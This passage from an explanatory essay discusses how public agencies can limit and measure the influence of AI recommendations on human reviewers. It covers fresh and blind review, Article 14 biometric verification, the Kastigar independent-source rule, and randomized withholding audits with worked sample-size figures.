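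Fresh review takes many hours, but an agency can compare that time with the harm it prevents. In the earlier example, a withdrawn model wrongly marked 10,000 claims for denial. If reviewers who try to ignore the scores deny 4,500 of those claims, and fresh review would deny 4,000, then fresh review prevents 500 denials. At half an hour per file, reviewing every claim afresh takes 5,000 hours, or 10 hours for each extra denial avoided.

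Reviewing only the 4,500 denied claims would take 2,250 hours, or 4.5 hours for each extra denial. This favours some claimants, because reviewers disagree about close cases even without AI, so a second look at denials alone will overturn some that were correct. An agency might accept that when people could lose the money they live on. Rechecking only the scans marked "cancer" would be a much worse choice for a hospital, since it would miss the tumours that a faulty system had marked "clear".

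#### What blind review leaves in place

Hiding the output does not make a reviewer fully independent of the AI. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) analyses this problem in software security, where one AI model may write code and another may check it. Ghanem argues that a person who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer independent of it. But two checkers who never communicate can also make the same mistakes, because some cases are hard for everyone. Ghanem measures this by comparing how often a checker misses the first system's own errors with how often it misses errors that someone planted independently.

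A version for the benefits office would be

coincident-failure ratio = (share of honest claims reviewers deny when the AI also gets them wrong) / (share of honest claims reviewers deny when nobody selects claims by the AI's answer)

A ratio of 1 means that reviewers find the cases the AI gets wrong no harder than other cases. Suppose blind reviewers wrongly deny 10% of honest claims overall, but 20% of those the AI gets wrong, because these files contain misleading details such as address gaps. Suppose also that reviewers who see the AI's recommendation wrongly deny 40% of the claims it gets wrong. Dividing both rates by the same 10% gives a ratio of 2 for blind reviewers and 4 for exposed ones. Hiding the recommendation removes much of the shared error, but the misleading details in the files still cause some.

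The same reasoning applies to the strictest rule in Article 14. Before anyone acts on a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as face recognition, at least two competent people must separately verify it. The law can exempt policing, migration and border control. If each person misses 10% of false matches and their errors are unrelated, 1% will get past both. If seeing the system's answer raises each person's miss rate to 30%, 9% will get past both, or more if the same lookalikes fool them both. An agency could reduce this risk by showing each verifier several similar faces without revealing which one the system chose.

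### Proving an independent source

An agency cannot always have someone new decide the case again, and it will sometimes discover the fault months after the decision. American criminal law has a rule for officials who already have information they must not use. In *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court held that the government can force a witness to give self-incriminating testimony if it guarantees not to use the testimony, or anything derived from it, to prosecute him. If it prosecutes him later, the burden is on the government to prove that its evidence came from a source "wholly independent" of the testimony.

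Under an equivalent rule for AI, an agency that withdrew a faulty score would have to show that each denial rested on grounds that did not come from the score. The burden of proof would fall on the agency, which has records the claimant lacks. Those records may not be enough to prove where the grounds came from, however. Justice Marshall, dissenting in *Kastigar*, argued that even an honest prosecutor cannot be certain how information has travelled through a large bureaucracy.

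The prosecution of Oliver North, a former White House aide, shows how demanding the rule can be. North testified to Congress on television in 1987 under this kind of immunity. Prosecutors had sealed evidence beforehand so they could prove where it came from, and a jury convicted him in 1989. A year later, an appeals court set the convictions aside because the trial judge had not checked closely enough whether North's testimony had influenced the witnesses. The case ended in 1991 after an important witness said North's testimony had influenced his own.

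Sealing documents could prove where they came from, but it could not protect the memories of witnesses who had watched television. Similarly, a benefits office could show that the address history was in the file before the score arrived, but not that the reviewer would have found the gap suspicious without the score. If the reviewer recorded her answer before seeing the score, that record would show where her judgement came from, as sealing does for a document.

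*Kastigar* also covers evidence that officials find because of the forbidden information. Suppose a fraud score leads an office to request bank statements, which reveal income the claimant did not declare. If the score was wrong, the statements are still accurate, and a fresh reviewer should be able to use them. If the agency had no right to calculate the score, using the statements would let it benefit from breaking the rule, so the stricter *Kastigar* approach makes more sense.

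### Withholding the output at random

Separating people protects individual cases. An agency can also measure how much its AI influences reviewers in general by withholding the recommendation in a random share of cases. The system still produces and stores a recommendation for these cases but hides it from reviewers. Among all the cases the AI recommended rejecting, the agency then compares the decisions of reviewers who saw the recommendation with those of reviewers who did not.

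Suppose exposed reviewers reject 62% of these cases and blind reviewers reject 50%. The recommendation appears to raise the rejection rate by 12 percentage points, but with few cases the gap could be due to chance. The number of cases needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap, at the usual 5% level of significance, is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

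where p₁ and p₂ are the two rejection rates. For rates of 62% and 50%, this gives

n = 7.85 × (0.2356 + 0.25) / 0.0144 ≈ 265

Adding a few cases because the formula is approximate brings this to about 270 per group. Detecting a 5-point gap, with rates of 55% and 50%, takes about 1,560 cases per group. Even an audit large enough to detect a gap will measure it imprecisely. With 270 cases in each group and a measured gap of 12 points, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 to 20 points.

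The groups do not have to be the same size. If the AI would reject 30% of all cases and its output is withheld in one case out of ten, the agency can detect a 12-point gap with about 5,000 cases, 500 of them blind. Detecting a 5-point gap would take about 29,000 cases. A national agency might handle that many in a few weeks, while a small office might need years.

The agency should analyse the cases that the AI would approve separately. This invented example shows why.

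| AI's recommendation | Cases | Rejections if reviewers see it | Rejections if they do not | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject | 300 | 186 (62%) | 150 (50%) | +36 |
| Approve | 700 | 70 (10%) | 105 (15%) | −35 |
| All cases | 1,000 | 256 (25.6%) | 255 (25.5%) | +1 |

The recommendations change at least 71 decisions, but the overall rejection rate stays almost the same. An auditor who looked only at the bottom row would conclude that the AI had no influence.

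A gap is not necessarily a problem. If all 36 of the extra claims rejected were fraudulent, the recommendations improved those decisions. To find out, the agency would have to investigate a sample of cases more thoroughly than reviewers normally can.

The audit may also underestimate the system's influence, because reviewers may already have learned its patterns and may apply them even in blind cases. They may work harder on those cases if they know the agency is studying them. The agency should at least tell reviewers that it chooses blind cases at random, so that they do not take a missing recommendation as a sign that the AI was unsure.

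Withholding good advice can harm the people whose cases the agency picks. The agency can largely avoid this by recording the reviewer's blind decision for the audit, then showing her the recommendation and letting her revise. Her first answer may then be less careful, however.

So far the audit measures only how much the recommendation influences reviewers who have not been told to disregard it. To test whether reviewers can remove that influence, the agency could run an experiment that research on AI advice still lacks, adding a third group that sees the recommendation and then learns that it was invalid. It could use closed files, so that no claimant would be affected. If the third group rejected 56% of the cases, residual influence would be (56 − 50)/(62 − 50), or 0.5. Detecting the remaining 6-point effect would take about 1,080 cases per group, four times as many as detecting the original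 12-point effect.

### What the audit cannot show about a single case

A claimant whose claim was rejected cannot learn from the audit whether the AI's recommendation was the reason. Out of every 100 claims that the AI would reject, reviewers who see its recommendation reject 62 and reviewers who don't reject 50. If the recommendation never makes a reviewer more lenient, it caused 12 of the 62 rejections, or 19%, but the audit doesn't show which 12.

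The share could be much higher, because some reviewers may react against the recommendation and approve claims they would otherwise have rejected. At the extreme, all 50 claims that blind reviewers would approve are among the 62 that exposed reviewers reject. The recommendation would then have caused 50 of the 62 rejections, or 81%. This is implausible, but it fits the audit's figures as well as 19% does.

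Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to face this difficulty when they enforce the AI Act. A legal case often concerns one decision, which will rarely be enough to prove automation bias, and repeating the review as an experiment would probably cost too much. Many decisions also have no agreed correct answer to compare with the overseer's. They think courts will have to rely on experts who examine the conditions of the review, for example by checking time stamps for signs of inattention. A reviewer who approved a long file in 30 seconds probably did not read it. But the benefits reviewer spent an hour on her file, and time stamps would not show whether the score had influenced her.

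Appeals are not a dependable remedy if the person appealing has to show that the forbidden information mattered. Wistrich and colleagues cite a count that found appeals courts reversed 30 federal trial verdicts in 1990 because of errors about evidence, when federal courts held about 20,000 trials a year.

An agency can spare claimants this burden by giving anyone who challenges a rejection a new decision from a reviewer who has seen neither the AI output nor the first decision. The GDPR gives people a right to human intervention in some automated decisions, but it does not bar the human from seeing what the system recommended.
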